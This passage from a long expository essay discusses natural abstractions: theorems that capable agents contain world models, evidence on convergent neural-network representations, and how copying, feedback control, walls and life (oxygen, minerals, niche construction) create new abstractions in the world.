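Another group of theorems assumes that an agent succeeds under varied conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) show that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible. The model becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal.

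A causal model represents which variables influence which, and so what would happen if something interfered with one of them. A farmer who brings in the hay whenever the barometer falls will do well until a child starts playing with the barometer. A farmer who still does well after that must have learned, in some form, that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. The theorem's proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions under different changes, and Richens and Everitt tried this on synthetic data.

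The original theorem covers only decisions that affect the agent's payoff without first changing other parts of the environment, which excludes most of what an embedded agent does. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the payoff through such changes.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in each state are fixed. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable.

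Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*.

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. For a long series of pushes, it must choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one. A competent robot usually picks the more likely goal, so we can estimate roughly how often the door opens from the value of *k* at which the robot switches. If the goals have up to 101 subgoals and the robot's success rate is at least 90% of the best possible, the formula puts the estimate within about 7 percentage points of the true rate.

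The error shrinks as goals get longer. But Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, and the same action can be best in many different worlds. *E. coli* is close to this case, because it responds to what has happened over the past few seconds and doesn't plan.

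They also tested the method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result can hold even when the theorem's assumption doesn't, at least in a very small world.

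Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two variables always change together, an agent can pursue any goal in that world without knowing which influences the other. But it would need to know that as soon as something interfered with one of them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided *δ* is below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state. It also shows that for deterministic agents, choices between only two sequences of subgoals are enough to recover the probabilities.

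The extension to hidden states applies even to an agent whose sensors always give the same reading. This is because the goals refer to the world's true states, so a blind agent that wanders at random can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. To choose well between two such goals, it still has to know which one it is more likely to achieve. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal and know nothing about the world. Most evolved organisms probably lie between these extremes, since selection acts on whether an animal actually eats, while the animal can respond only to signs of food.

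These world-model theorems all take the list of variables or states as given. An embedded agent can't store a probability for every exact arrangement of the atoms around it, so the theorems can apply only after something has grouped those arrangements into a manageable number of states. The theorems imply that a capable agent knows how its states lead to one another, but they don't determine whether another capable agent would use the same states.

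### What trained networks have in common

Neural networks offer direct evidence on this, because researchers can train many of them separately and compare their internals. A network represents each input, such as a photograph, as a long list of numbers. Two networks may use entirely different numbers and still represent the same photographs as similar. A common test therefore counts how many of each photograph's nearest neighbours in one network are also its nearest neighbours in the other.

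Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found more similar representations in stronger models than in weaker ones. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. In 2024, Phillip Isola and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared model of reality. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then compared the representations. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean that every item had the same nearest neighbours in both models.

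More recent comparisons of scientific models found a similar trend. Models that take a molecule as a string of characters, a graph of bonds, or atoms positioned in space represent small molecules in very similar ways, even when they learned from different datasets. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, representations become more alike as the models become more accurate. Molecules are a favourable case for finding such similarity because chemistry has unusually distinct kinds.

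The scores may mislead, because larger networks can score higher for purely statistical reasons. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes work by Maria Brbić's group at the university that corrected for this. Much of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of representations disappeared, but networks still agreed about which items were close neighbours. This is a more modest kind of convergence, in which networks agree that a cat is more like a dog than a lorry without sharing one overall layout.

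Some of the remaining agreement may come from the people who produced the training data. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose which molecules to measure. Networks trained on such data could agree with one another and with us even if a learner with another source of data would divide up the world differently.

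The design of the learner matters too. Standard image classifiers usually agree with people about what is an apple, but an almost invisible change to a picture of one can make a classifier confidently label it a toaster. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, discusses an experiment in which Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. So the ordinary classifiers' "apple" matched ours on ordinary photographs but was a different abstraction, and a change in training brought it closer to ours.

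The post compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water, but also because both inherited a backbone. Squid live in water too but have no backbone, and they look quite different. This is close to the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which convergence may depend as much on the learners as on the world. One commenter replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to practically every learner. That is a fair reason to expect some convergence, though the toaster example suggests that those two pressures are not always enough.

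Variety in training also seems to matter, as one would expect from Wentworth's repaired theorem. In a 2020 experiment, an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun developed interpretable features only where the game's levels varied.

### How much depends on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* begins its sceptical case with a difference in sensors, comparing a colour camera with a black-and-white one. It then removes that difference by giving two agents the same view of a six-by-six board of pixels. Both agents can move a cursor and flip pixels between black and white, and both have to use short programs. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, while the other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle.

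The first agent will presumably form abstractions for "top half" and "bottom half", and the second for "rim" and "middle". These two ways of sorting the pixels share no information, because the proportion of pixels on the rim is the same in the top half (10 of 18) as in the whole image (20 of 36). The agents have the same world, senses and memory limits, and differ only in their goals.

Another critic put a similar argument to Wentworth about gases. Pressure is useful to people because they care about things such as tyres and weather, but someone who cares only about the position of one molecule seemingly has no use for it. Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume are still the right summary for predicting where that molecule will be much later, because collisions erase the other information. If someone cares about a detail that those three quantities don't help predict, no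 other summary will help either.

This is a good answer about goals, but it assumes that the observer's measurements are too coarse to follow individual molecules. The critic concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed. He added that some goals reward general intelligence, as in a game whose players find out what counts as winning only near the end. Until then, they do best to gather information and tools useful for many possible goals. An agent like that will track many abstractions and can pick up others when it needs them.

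Such agents can also get around the limits of their senses. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people built instruments to detect them. Some deafblind people have learned to understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat. Wentworth therefore expects differences in senses and goals to matter most for weak or specialised agents, which use different subsets of the available abstractions. He accepts that a lack of convergence among generally capable agents would count against his hypothesis.

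His main argument, in reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, is that an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason both efficiently and correctly. An agent could in principle avoid them and still predict correctly, for example by simulating everything at the level of quantum mechanics, but this would take exponentially more computation, data, or both. It could also use an abstraction that needs little computation and data but doesn't fit the world, and its predictions would then be wrong.

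The argument explains well why no organism tracks individual sugar molecules. It doesn't explain why an agent would prefer one summary to another when both are accurate and need few resources. "Top half" and "rim" both describe the board in this way. Wentworth also believes that the natural abstractions in any environment form a discrete set, so that agents choose from a list rather than a continuous range. This would make convergence much more likely, but none of the theorems about regulators or world models proves that the set is discrete.

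The pixel game is an unusually favourable case for the sceptics, though. There are 2³⁶ ways to sort its pixels into two labelled groups, about 69 billion, and no grouping is favoured over the others because the pixels don't affect one another and change only when an agent flips them. But in a gas, collisions soon make most groupings useless. The world therefore rules out nearly all the summaries an agent might use, and the agent's senses, goals and capacity determine which of the rest it uses. *E. coli* and a human chemist can both track the concentration of sugar in a pool, for example, but only the chemist has a use for the melting point of gold.

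An agent's surroundings include other agents. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* suggested putting both players on the same board. The player that cares about halves would then keep finding pixels that the other player had flipped. To predict which pixels would change next, it would need the concepts "rim" and "middle", which had no predictive use on that board until the other player began to act.

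## How acting on the surroundings creates new abstractions

The player whose goal concerned the rim created an abstraction as a side effect of pursuing that goal. It kept flipping pixels until the board matched its goal, which made the pixels on the rim resemble one another. Seeing a few of them then helped the other player predict the rest.

Most actions do not create new abstractions. If you clap in a quiet room, the air briefly carries a detailed record of the clap, but a minute later almost nothing remains except a trace of heat. The Telephone Theorem applies to what an agent does as well as to what it observes. An agent can influence distant places and times only through information that is preserved along the way, so to create an abstraction it needs some way to make its effects last.

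### From a target to a plan

Thane Ruthenis's essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* describes planning as a mirror image of perception. Perception works back from observations to their causes, while planning works back from a desired outcome through the chain of things that would cause it, until it reaches something the agent can do. A gardener who wants a row of a hundred lettuces in June works back to seedlings, then to seeds and damp soil, and then to visiting a shop and filling a watering can.

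The plan is far shorter than a full description of the row. The gardener can't remember a position for every leaf or place the leaves by hand, so the plan has to be something like "one seed every 30 centimetres, and water daily", with the remaining details left to the seeds' growth. Even choosing a separate spot for each seed, out of 1,024 possible spots, would take 1,000 bits, while the spacing rule takes a few words. An agent's target has to fit into a small memory and be reachable through a limited number of actions, so what the agent makes on purpose tends to be simple in the agent's own terms. This doesn't mean the result is also simple in the terms of the original system.

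Ruthenis also treats a goal as a target probability distribution, which gives desirable outcomes high probabilities. Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) makes this exact. Let *P* be the actual distribution of outcomes and *Q* the target, and suppose that someone records outcomes in the code that would be most efficient if *Q* were true. The average length of a record is

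*Σ P(x) × (−log₂ Q(x)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)*.

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed when a code designed for *Q* is used for outcomes that follow *P*. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, any utility function corresponds to some target *Q*, and maximising expected utility is the same as making the records as short as possible.

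Suppose the gardener's target gives each marked spot a 15/16 chance of containing a lettuce in June. The code for this target uses about 0.09 bits to record a lettuce and 4 bits to record anything else. If an untended spot has a 1% chance of containing a lettuce, its average record is 3.96 bits long, made up of 0.08 bits of entropy and 3.88 bits of divergence. If sowing and weeding raise the chance to 90%, the average record falls to 0.48 bits, made up of 0.47 bits of entropy and 0.01 bits of divergence. The gardener has made the contents of each spot harder to predict, but has brought the chance of a lettuce much closer to the target.

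Hafner, Ortega and colleagues point out in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) that as an agent brings the world closer to its target, the target also becomes a better predictor of the world. An agent can use perception to fit its beliefs to the world, or act to make the world fit them. In March, "a row of lettuces" describes only what a gardener wants. By June, a passer-by who knows nothing about the gardener can look at one end of the row and predict what is growing at the other.

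This account is too general to show that any particular agent creates an abstraction. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a world with 100 bits of state and an agent that dislikes a quarter of the possible states, chosen at random. Even if the agent always avoids those states, 99.58 bits of uncertainty remain, and the avoided states have nothing in common. Hafner and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework can describe any system that has settled down, by taking its actual behaviour as the target. A stone lying at the bottom of a hill would therefore count as having achieved its goal.

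Natural latents provide a more useful test. Wentworth and Lorell show that two parts of the world have an exact natural latent if and only if some quantity has the same value whichever part you compute it from, and the parts are otherwise independent. An agent can therefore create a natural latent by making a quantity match across parts of the world where it used to vary separately. It can do this across space by copying a pattern, or across time by holding a quantity steady. It can also build walls to keep out whatever would make the values differ again.

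### Copying a pattern

To see what copying does, suppose a thousand sites each have ten switches, each set up or down by a separate fair coin toss. The total entropy is 10,000 bits, and the sites share no information. The only variable that satisfies both natural latent conditions is a constant, which carries no information about the sites.

A copier now chooses one of the 1,024 ten-bit patterns at random and writes it at every site. Each bit it writes has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

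| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy of the sites | 10,000 bits | about 818 bits |
| Information shared by any two sites | 0 bits | about 8.6 bits |
| Uncertainty about the copier's pattern after seeing one site | 10 bits | about 0.81 bits |

The remaining entropy has two sources. An observer doesn't know which pattern the copier chose, which accounts for 10 bits. The observer also doesn't know which of the 10,000 bits are wrong. A 1% chance of error has an entropy of −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0808 bits, so the errors account for about 808 bits.

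Matching switches at two sites disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of the time. Someone who has seen one switch therefore has about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the other, so each pair shares about 0.86 bits and ten pairs share about 8.6 bits.

The copier's pattern satisfies mediation exactly, because once you know it, the sites differ only through independent copying errors. It satisfies the strong form of redundancy approximately, since knowing a single site leaves 10 × 0.0808, or about 0.81 bits of the original 10, uncertain. If each part is a group of five sites, knowing one part leaves only about 0.0008 bits uncertain. The weak form holds almost perfectly even for single sites, because an observer missing any one of them can still work out the pattern from the other 999.

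The sites have lost nearly 9,200 bits of entropy, but the copier has not made the world as a whole any more orderly. The exact laws of physics never turn two different states of the whole world into the same state, so overwriting the switches must leave traces of their old positions elsewhere. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, use this fact, known as Landauer's principle, to show that the entropy of a controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much as the entropy of the controlled system falls. If the copier releases the lost entropy as heat at room temperature, it must release at least about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That is far too little to feel, though real machines release much more.

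The example depends on the copier working from one original. If each site instead copied the site before it, errors would build up. After 100 rounds, a copied bit would disagree with the original about 43% of the time, and the whole ten-bit copy would share only about 0.13 bits of information with the original. If the copier made three copies in each round and used the majority value of each bit as the next original, only about 3% of bits would be wrong after 100 rounds. Long chains of copies need some kind of repair, such as the DNA repair in cells.

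Copying does not require an agent. A growing salt crystal repeats the same arrangement of ions billions of times. But the properties of the ions, together with conditions such as pressure, determine that arrangement, whereas the copier could have written any of 1,024 patterns just as easily. To explain why the switches form this particular pattern, you have to know what was stored in the copier.

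### Holding a quantity steady

Reading a thermometer reduces only your own uncertainty about the temperature of the room. Touchette and Lloyd point out that reducing every observer's uncertainty, including that of people who never see a reading, requires acting on the room itself, as a thermostat does.

Their main theorem limits how much such feedback can achieve:

*ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)*.

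Here *ΔH_closed* is the reduction in the system's entropy when the controller can respond to what it observes, and *ΔH_open* is the largest reduction possible without observation. *I(X;C)* is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller. Each bit of information the controller gathers therefore lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one extra bit.

Their simplest example is a single random bit that the controller can either flip or leave alone. Flipping it blindly leaves it as random as before. A controller that knows the bit's value can always turn it into a zero, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. The copier didn't need to read the switches' old positions because its actions were more powerful and could force a switch into a chosen position wherever it started.

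The same reasoning applies to a room whose temperature is equally likely to be in any of 16 one-degree bands, and so has 4 bits of entropy. If the equipment can only raise or lower the temperature by a chosen amount, bringing the room reliably into one band takes at least four readings from a sensor that reports only "too warm" or "too cold". Controlling a real room takes less information because the room leaks heat, which draws different starting temperatures towards the same value without any measurement.

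Chaotic systems are harder to control. If a system doubles every small error at each step and the controller can't prevent this, the controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep the system in the same range. Feedback can therefore preserve a quantity that chaos would otherwise erase, as long as the controller keeps observing.

A steady quantity can become an abstraction. Suppose you visit a house whose owner has set the thermostat to a whole number of degrees from 16 to 23. All eight settings are equally likely, and the thermostat keeps the room within 0.4 degrees of its setting. You can identify the setting from one reading at any hour, which gives you 3 bits of information. Once you know the setting, today's small deviation from it barely helps you predict next week's. The setting is therefore approximately a natural latent between readings a week apart.

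If you already know that the owner always keeps the house at 20 °C, two temperature readings share almost no information, because a known constant has no entropy. Control helps here by lowering the temperature's entropy at every moment. Searching only for shared information would miss some of the most successful examples of control, because they leave so little uncertainty.

Control also changes which older abstractions are useful. In an unheated house, the outdoor temperature predicts the indoor temperature well. Once the thermostat is working, the outdoor temperature predicts little about the indoor temperature but a great deal about the gas bill.

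### Building walls

In the earlier example of a natural latent in a gas, a pinhole joins two chambers. A molecule with a one-in-a-million chance of crossing in any second stays in its chamber for about 12 days on average. If the box is 10 centimetres wide and full of air, removing the partition lets the molecules in the two halves mix within minutes. Someone who adds the partition therefore makes "which half a molecule is in" a good summary for days instead of minutes.

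The sealed, insulated box of gas depends on walls in the same way. The total energy of a body of gas predicts its future only if little energy enters or leaves, and air in an open valley constantly exchanges heat and molecules with its surroundings. Walls limit this exchange without changing any law of physics. In a vacuum flask, for example, "the temperature of the coffee" stays useful for an afternoon rather than half an hour.

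Walls also make copying and control easier. A printed page lasts longer in a library book than outdoors in the rain. A thermostat in a well-insulated house has fewer disturbances to correct, so it needs less information to keep the temperature steady. With walls between them, different parts of the world can also have different values of the same variable at the same time. A bedroom can stay at 17 °C while the kitchen stays at 21 °C, so it becomes useful to know which room something is in.

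A perfect wall would be much less useful, because if no influence could cross it in either direction, a pattern inside might last forever without helping to predict anything outside. Isolation also limits what the inside can do. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that a finite, deterministic, isolated system must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. For example, a row of ten black or white cells has only 1,024 possible states, so under any fixed rule it starts to repeat within 1,024 steps.

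They then let the rule change over time, in three ways. The version in which the changes depended on both the row's own state and its environment was best at producing long, non-repeating behaviour, and was the only one that kept doing so as the systems grew larger. The rows are far simpler than anything alive, so this result is suggestive at best. But it fits the fact that most useful walls have doors, valves or pores, which let some influences through and block others.

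### What separates an abstraction from clutter

Copying, control and walls account for only a small part of what an agent does to its surroundings. A carpenter who makes a set of six chairs also makes thousands of specks of sawdust. The shape of one chair helps predict the shapes of the others, and each chair keeps its shape for decades and affects where people sit. The exact position of one speck predicts almost nothing about the other specks and will change with the next draught.

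The chairs differ from the positions of the specks in how often they repeat, how long they last and how much they help predict distant things. An abstraction doesn't need all three equally. Ruthenis distinguishes summaries of many examples of a kind, such as trees, from summaries of the parts of one object, such as a spinning gear. A gear's shape may be unique, but it lasts, and every piece of the gear rotates at the same rate. Copying mainly produces abstractions of the first kind, while control and walls mainly produce the second.

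One copy of a repeated pattern always helps to predict the others, so any repeated pattern meets the weakest form of the usefulness condition, even identical scratches inside a thousand sealed watches. The abstractions that matter most also help to predict other things, as the shape of a chair predicts the posture of the person using it.

An agent's intentions don't reliably indicate which of its effects are clutter. The carpenter did not want sawdust, but only the exact positions of the specks are clutter. "Sawdust" is a good abstraction because all the specks have similar compositions and burn in similar ways.

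Simple rules can produce either structure or clutter, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues found in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). They used rows of 64 black or white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

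- Under rule 15, the models soon learned to predict the result almost perfectly, because the rule produces only simple, repetitive behaviour.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the final row looked random to them.
- Under rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving with more computation, because the results contained a mixture of randomness and learnable structure.

All three rules are deterministic and equally short. The amount of activity in a system therefore does not predict how many new abstractions it will contain.

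Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a similar distinction with a television. If it shows pure static, a viewer soon learns that every picture is equally random and then has nothing more to learn. If it keeps switching to unrelated channels at random, it continues to surprise the viewer, but watching earlier channels doesn't help predict later ones. Hughes and colleagues therefore require an open-ended system to keep producing things that are learnable as well as surprising.

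### Whether anything is really new

One objection to every example so far is that, if the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world before the copier began already determined what every switch would look like afterwards. A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World Models Part 4*, a post about whether simple, high-level models can describe the universe, observes that the lowest-level laws and the initial conditions are enough to generate the whole history. In the discussion, the post's author describes later structures as implicit in earlier states that look unstructured. On this view, the copier has added nothing, because a complete description of the earlier world already contained the pattern.

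Information theory supports the objection. Applying a deterministic function *f* to a variable *X* cannot increase its entropy, so *H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)*. Description length obeys a similar rule. The shortest program for the result is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for the starting point and the function together. In the copying example, the copier already stored the ten-bit pattern before the first switch moved.

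The objection concerns how much information exists, but an abstraction depends on how the parts of the world are related during some period. Copying raised the information shared by any two sites from zero to 8.6 bits. The pattern already existed, but it summarized a thousand sites only after it was copied to them.

Novelty can also be defined relative to an observer's model. Hughes and colleagues hold fixed the model that an observer has learned by a certain time. They call a system novel if, after any later point, it will eventually produce something that this model predicts less well than what the system produced at that point. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes the same approach. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) puts more weight on differences between observers, since one may see a new kind of thing where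 another sees a slight variation on an old one.

This definition doesn't quite fit the copier. A model fitted to the sites before copying gives each switch even odds, so it needs 10,000 bits to record the switches both before and after copying, and its predictions get no worse. But after copying, a better model is available. An observer who starts learning again needs 10 bits for the first site, about 1.4 for the second, and only about 0.81 for each site once the pattern is clear. The gap between the old model and the best new one has grown from zero to about 9,182 bits. This gap seems a better measure of a new abstraction than surprise alone. It is also zero if someone merely sets every switch at random again.

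A defender of the objection could correctly reply that these figures reflect the observer's ignorance, since someone who knew the exact state of the switches, the copier and everything around them would have had no uncertainty to reduce. But no embedded agent could know all this. In a chaotic world, the further ahead an agent wants to predict, the more precisely it must measure the present, and it also needs the time and memory to work out what follows from those measurements.

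Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard results seem to rule out new information because they assume observers with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could predict Conway's Game of Life by running its rule, without needing any other concept. A more limited observer does better by learning which kinds of object appear on the grid and how they move and collide, although the rule is defined only in terms of cells and their neighbours. The rule and the starting grid fully determine these objects, but an observer who can't run the whole grid still has to discover them.

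A subsystem doesn't create information from nothing, and an abstraction can be new only relative to some earlier period or model. Someone who treats the entire history of the world as a single object has no "before" to compare it with. But the relations between parts of the world still change, and a limited observer has to learn new summaries when they do.

However, comparing one period with another can give a subsystem credit for abstractions it did not create. If a pond freezes while a duck is swimming on it, the ice has a lasting shape that the water lacked, but the duck did not create it. Adams and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a system's behaviour as innovative only if no isolated system of the same size, following one fixed rule, could have produced it. They deliberately exclude parts of a larger system that follows a single fixed rule throughout, so if our universe is such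 a system, nothing in it qualifies. For ducks and copiers, a looser test is more useful, which is whether the abstraction would have fitted the same surroundings if the subsystem had been absent. By this test, the duck did not create the ice's shape, because the pond would have frozen anyway, but the copier did create the pattern in the switches, because they would otherwise have stayed random.

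## What life added

Life also makes copies, but each copy can make more. After nearly four billion years, copies of a few early patterns cover the Earth. Some summaries of the planet's surface, such as the temperature of a rock pool, would apply even if there had never been life, while others apply only because organisms have lived there.

### Genes and species

The copier in the earlier example got 1% of its bits wrong, and when each switch site copied the one before it, 100 rounds destroyed nearly all the information. *E. coli* makes about one mistake per thousand copies of its entire 4.6-million-letter genome. At that rate, even without selection, a gene of 1,000 letters would have only about a 20% chance of changing in a million generations.

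Selection preserves some genes for much longer. Histone H4, a protein that helps to package DNA, is a chain of 102 amino acids. The cow and pea versions differ at only two of them, although the two lineages separated more than a billion years ago. Accurate copying can't explain this, because the gene's letters differ much more at the many places where a change doesn't alter the protein. The protein stayed nearly the same because organisms with a damaged histone left few or no descendants.

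You can therefore predict the protein's sequence in a cow from its sequence in a pea, so it satisfies redundancy very well. Mediation is less exact for genes in general. If you know the sequence that two distantly related animals inherited from their common ancestor, seeing one animal's copy barely helps you predict the other's. But two sisters also share mutations that arose in their recent ancestors, so biologists need summaries at several levels, from families and breeds up to species and larger groups.

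An animal's species summarises an unusually large amount about it. Someone who recognises a red fox by its face can predict that it has 42 teeth and vertical pupils, that its pregnancies last about 52 days, and thousands of other traits, including the enzymes in its liver. These traits stay together because foxes breed with other foxes and not with wolves. The traits aren't fully independent even when the species is known, since a fox's sex and age still affect many of them at once.

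Species also have less definite boundaries than chemical elements. Every atom has a whole number of protons, so none falls between two elements. But foxes and wolves had a common ancestor roughly ten million years ago, and each descends from it through an unbroken chain of parents and offspring. If every animal in those chains were alive today, nobody could say where foxes began. The concept of a species works well for animals living now largely because the intermediate ones have died.

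Species is a less reliable guide to the traits of bacteria, which can pick up genes from other lineages. About a quarter of the genes in one strain of *E. coli* that causes food poisoning are missing from the standard laboratory strain. A particular resistance gene is often a better predictor of whether a bacterium will survive an antibiotic than its species is.

### Acting without foresight

If one bacterium in a million has a mutation that lets it leave 1% more descendants per generation than the others, half the population will carry the mutation after about 1,400 generations. At one generation every 20 minutes, that takes less than three weeks. This happens without any bacterium comparing the two versions of the gene or wanting either to spread.

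Individual organisms can still have goals. A fox stalking a vole fits the definition of an embedded agent, and inherited genes helped build its brain. The biosphere as a whole acts only in the sense that organisms act and their effects add up. It has no memory or goal of its own, and no competition among biospheres favoured those that managed their planets well.

The history of oxygen shows especially clearly that life changed the planet without foresight. Cyanobacteria use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. For a long time, dissolved iron and volcanic gases used up almost all of it. River sediments from that time contain grains of pyrite, a mineral that breaks down quickly in today's air, and sulphur isotopes in rocks from that time suggest that the atmosphere had less than a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in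 the air, and it was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive.

Cyanobacteria released oxygen as a waste product, but its concentration became one of the best summaries of the planet's surface. Winds mix the air so well that a measurement on one continent predicts the concentration on all the others, and the concentration helps to predict which metals will corrode and which microbes can live in a given place. Wildfire also depends on life, for both its oxygen and its fuel, and the oldest known charcoal is only a little over 400 million years old.

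Ribbonfarm's *Matter and Life*, an essay on how organisms reshape materials, claims that free oxygen exists only because of life, which is nearly true of the Earth but not of planets in general. Hazen, Burns and colleagues point out in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024) that sunlight can drive reactions that release hydrogen in a lifeless atmosphere, and that the planet's surface becomes more oxidised when this hydrogen escapes into space.

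### Counting minerals

Oxygen also changed the rocks. Malachite, a green copper mineral, typically forms when copper ores near the surface react with water, carbon dioxide and oxygen. Without oxygen in the air, most of those ores would have stayed as they were.

Robert Hazen, a mineralogist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, has spent years estimating how many minerals exist because of such changes. He counts mineral species, each with its own combination of chemical composition and crystal structure. According to *The Paleomineralogy of the Hadean Eon Revisited*, his preliminary list for the Earth's first half-billion years has 420 species. *A critical review of mineral–microbe interaction and co-evolution* gives totals of about 1,500 species before oxygen built up, more than 4,000 afterwards and more than 5,000 today.

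These totals don't show how many species depend on life, because a mineral can form in several ways. *Deciphering Biosignatures in Planetary Contexts* attributes two-thirds of known species directly or indirectly to life. For a more detailed count in 2022, Hazen and his colleague Shaunna Morrison listed 57 ways minerals form, such as condensation from volcanic gas, weathering by oxygen-rich water and growth in burning coal mines, and recorded which could produce each of 5,659 species. Biological processes, including human activities such as mining, could produce 2,707 of the species, or about 48%, but only about 34% of all the species listed formed exclusively through such processes.

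The lower figure matches the looser test for ducks and copiers, which is whether an abstraction would have fitted the same surroundings without the subsystem. By that test, life added about 1,900 kinds of mineral. Many of these minerals are rare, so the count is a poor measure of how much they help anyone to predict. Life probably changed the Earth's surface more by making limestone common than by making hundreds of minerals that exist only as a few small crystals.

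### Altering the conditions of selection

By adding oxygen to the air, cyanobacteria changed which organisms could thrive. Biologists call this niche construction: organisms alter their surroundings in ways that affect selection on themselves, their descendants or other species. A beaver dam turns a stream into a pond, where different plants and insects thrive and beavers benefit more from swimming well.

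Kevin Laland, John Odling-Smee and Marcus Feldman built simple mathematical models of this process in the 1990s. In one type of model, a gene affects how much organisms improve a resource, such as soil, and the state of the resource determines which version of a second gene does better. The state of the resource also depends on what earlier generations did.

Suppose the quality of the soil equals the average share of soil-improvers in the population over the last 100 generations. One version of the second gene does better when that average is above one half, and the other when it is below. If soil-improvers go from almost none of the population to almost all of it within a few generations, the average takes about 50 generations to pass one half. Until then, selection keeps favouring the version suited to poor soil. If the soil-improvers later die out, selection keeps favouring the version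 suited to rich soil for about 50 generations.

To predict how the second gene will spread, you therefore need to know both which organisms are alive now and the quality of the soil, which summarises what their ancestors did. Many biologists regard niche construction as ordinary natural selection in a changing environment and see no need to treat it as a separate evolutionary process. Soil quality is a useful summary because of the delay in the model, which both sides can accept.

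Organisms also came to track the new conditions. Many of the early microbes could live only without oxygen, but many of their descendants use it, because it lets them get far more energy from the same food. *E. coli* can live with or without oxygen. It has a protein containing a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms that oxygen breaks apart, and the state of this cluster helps determine which genes the bacterium uses. Oxygen was once a by-product of some bacteria, and other bacteria came to carry information about its concentration and act on it.

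### New levels

Sometimes the copies join together. In an experiment published in 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues grew ten populations of single-celled yeast in test tubes. Every day, they let the tubes stand briefly and used only the cells that sank fastest to start the next day's culture. Within 60 days, all ten populations consisted mostly of snowflake-shaped clusters, in which new cells stayed attached to their parents. Large clusters broke into smaller ones, which grew in turn.

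At the start of the experiment, you could predict how fast a cell would sink, and so whether it would survive the day, from the properties of that cell alone. By the end, the yeast had evolved clusters, and you needed to know the size of the cell's cluster, a quantity that had described almost nothing in the tubes before then.

Animals take this much further, using copying, control and barriers. Nearly all the cells in a fox carry copies of the genome of one fertilised egg, so a drop of blood is enough to identify the whole animal. Its body stays within a degree or two of the same temperature all year, and its skin keeps most outside chemicals away from its cells. The cells also respond to summaries of the body's state. After a meal, for example, insulin signals to muscle and fat cells that blood sugar is high. This resembles Flack's criterion for a new level of organisation, in which nearly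 all the parts use such summaries and largely agree on them.

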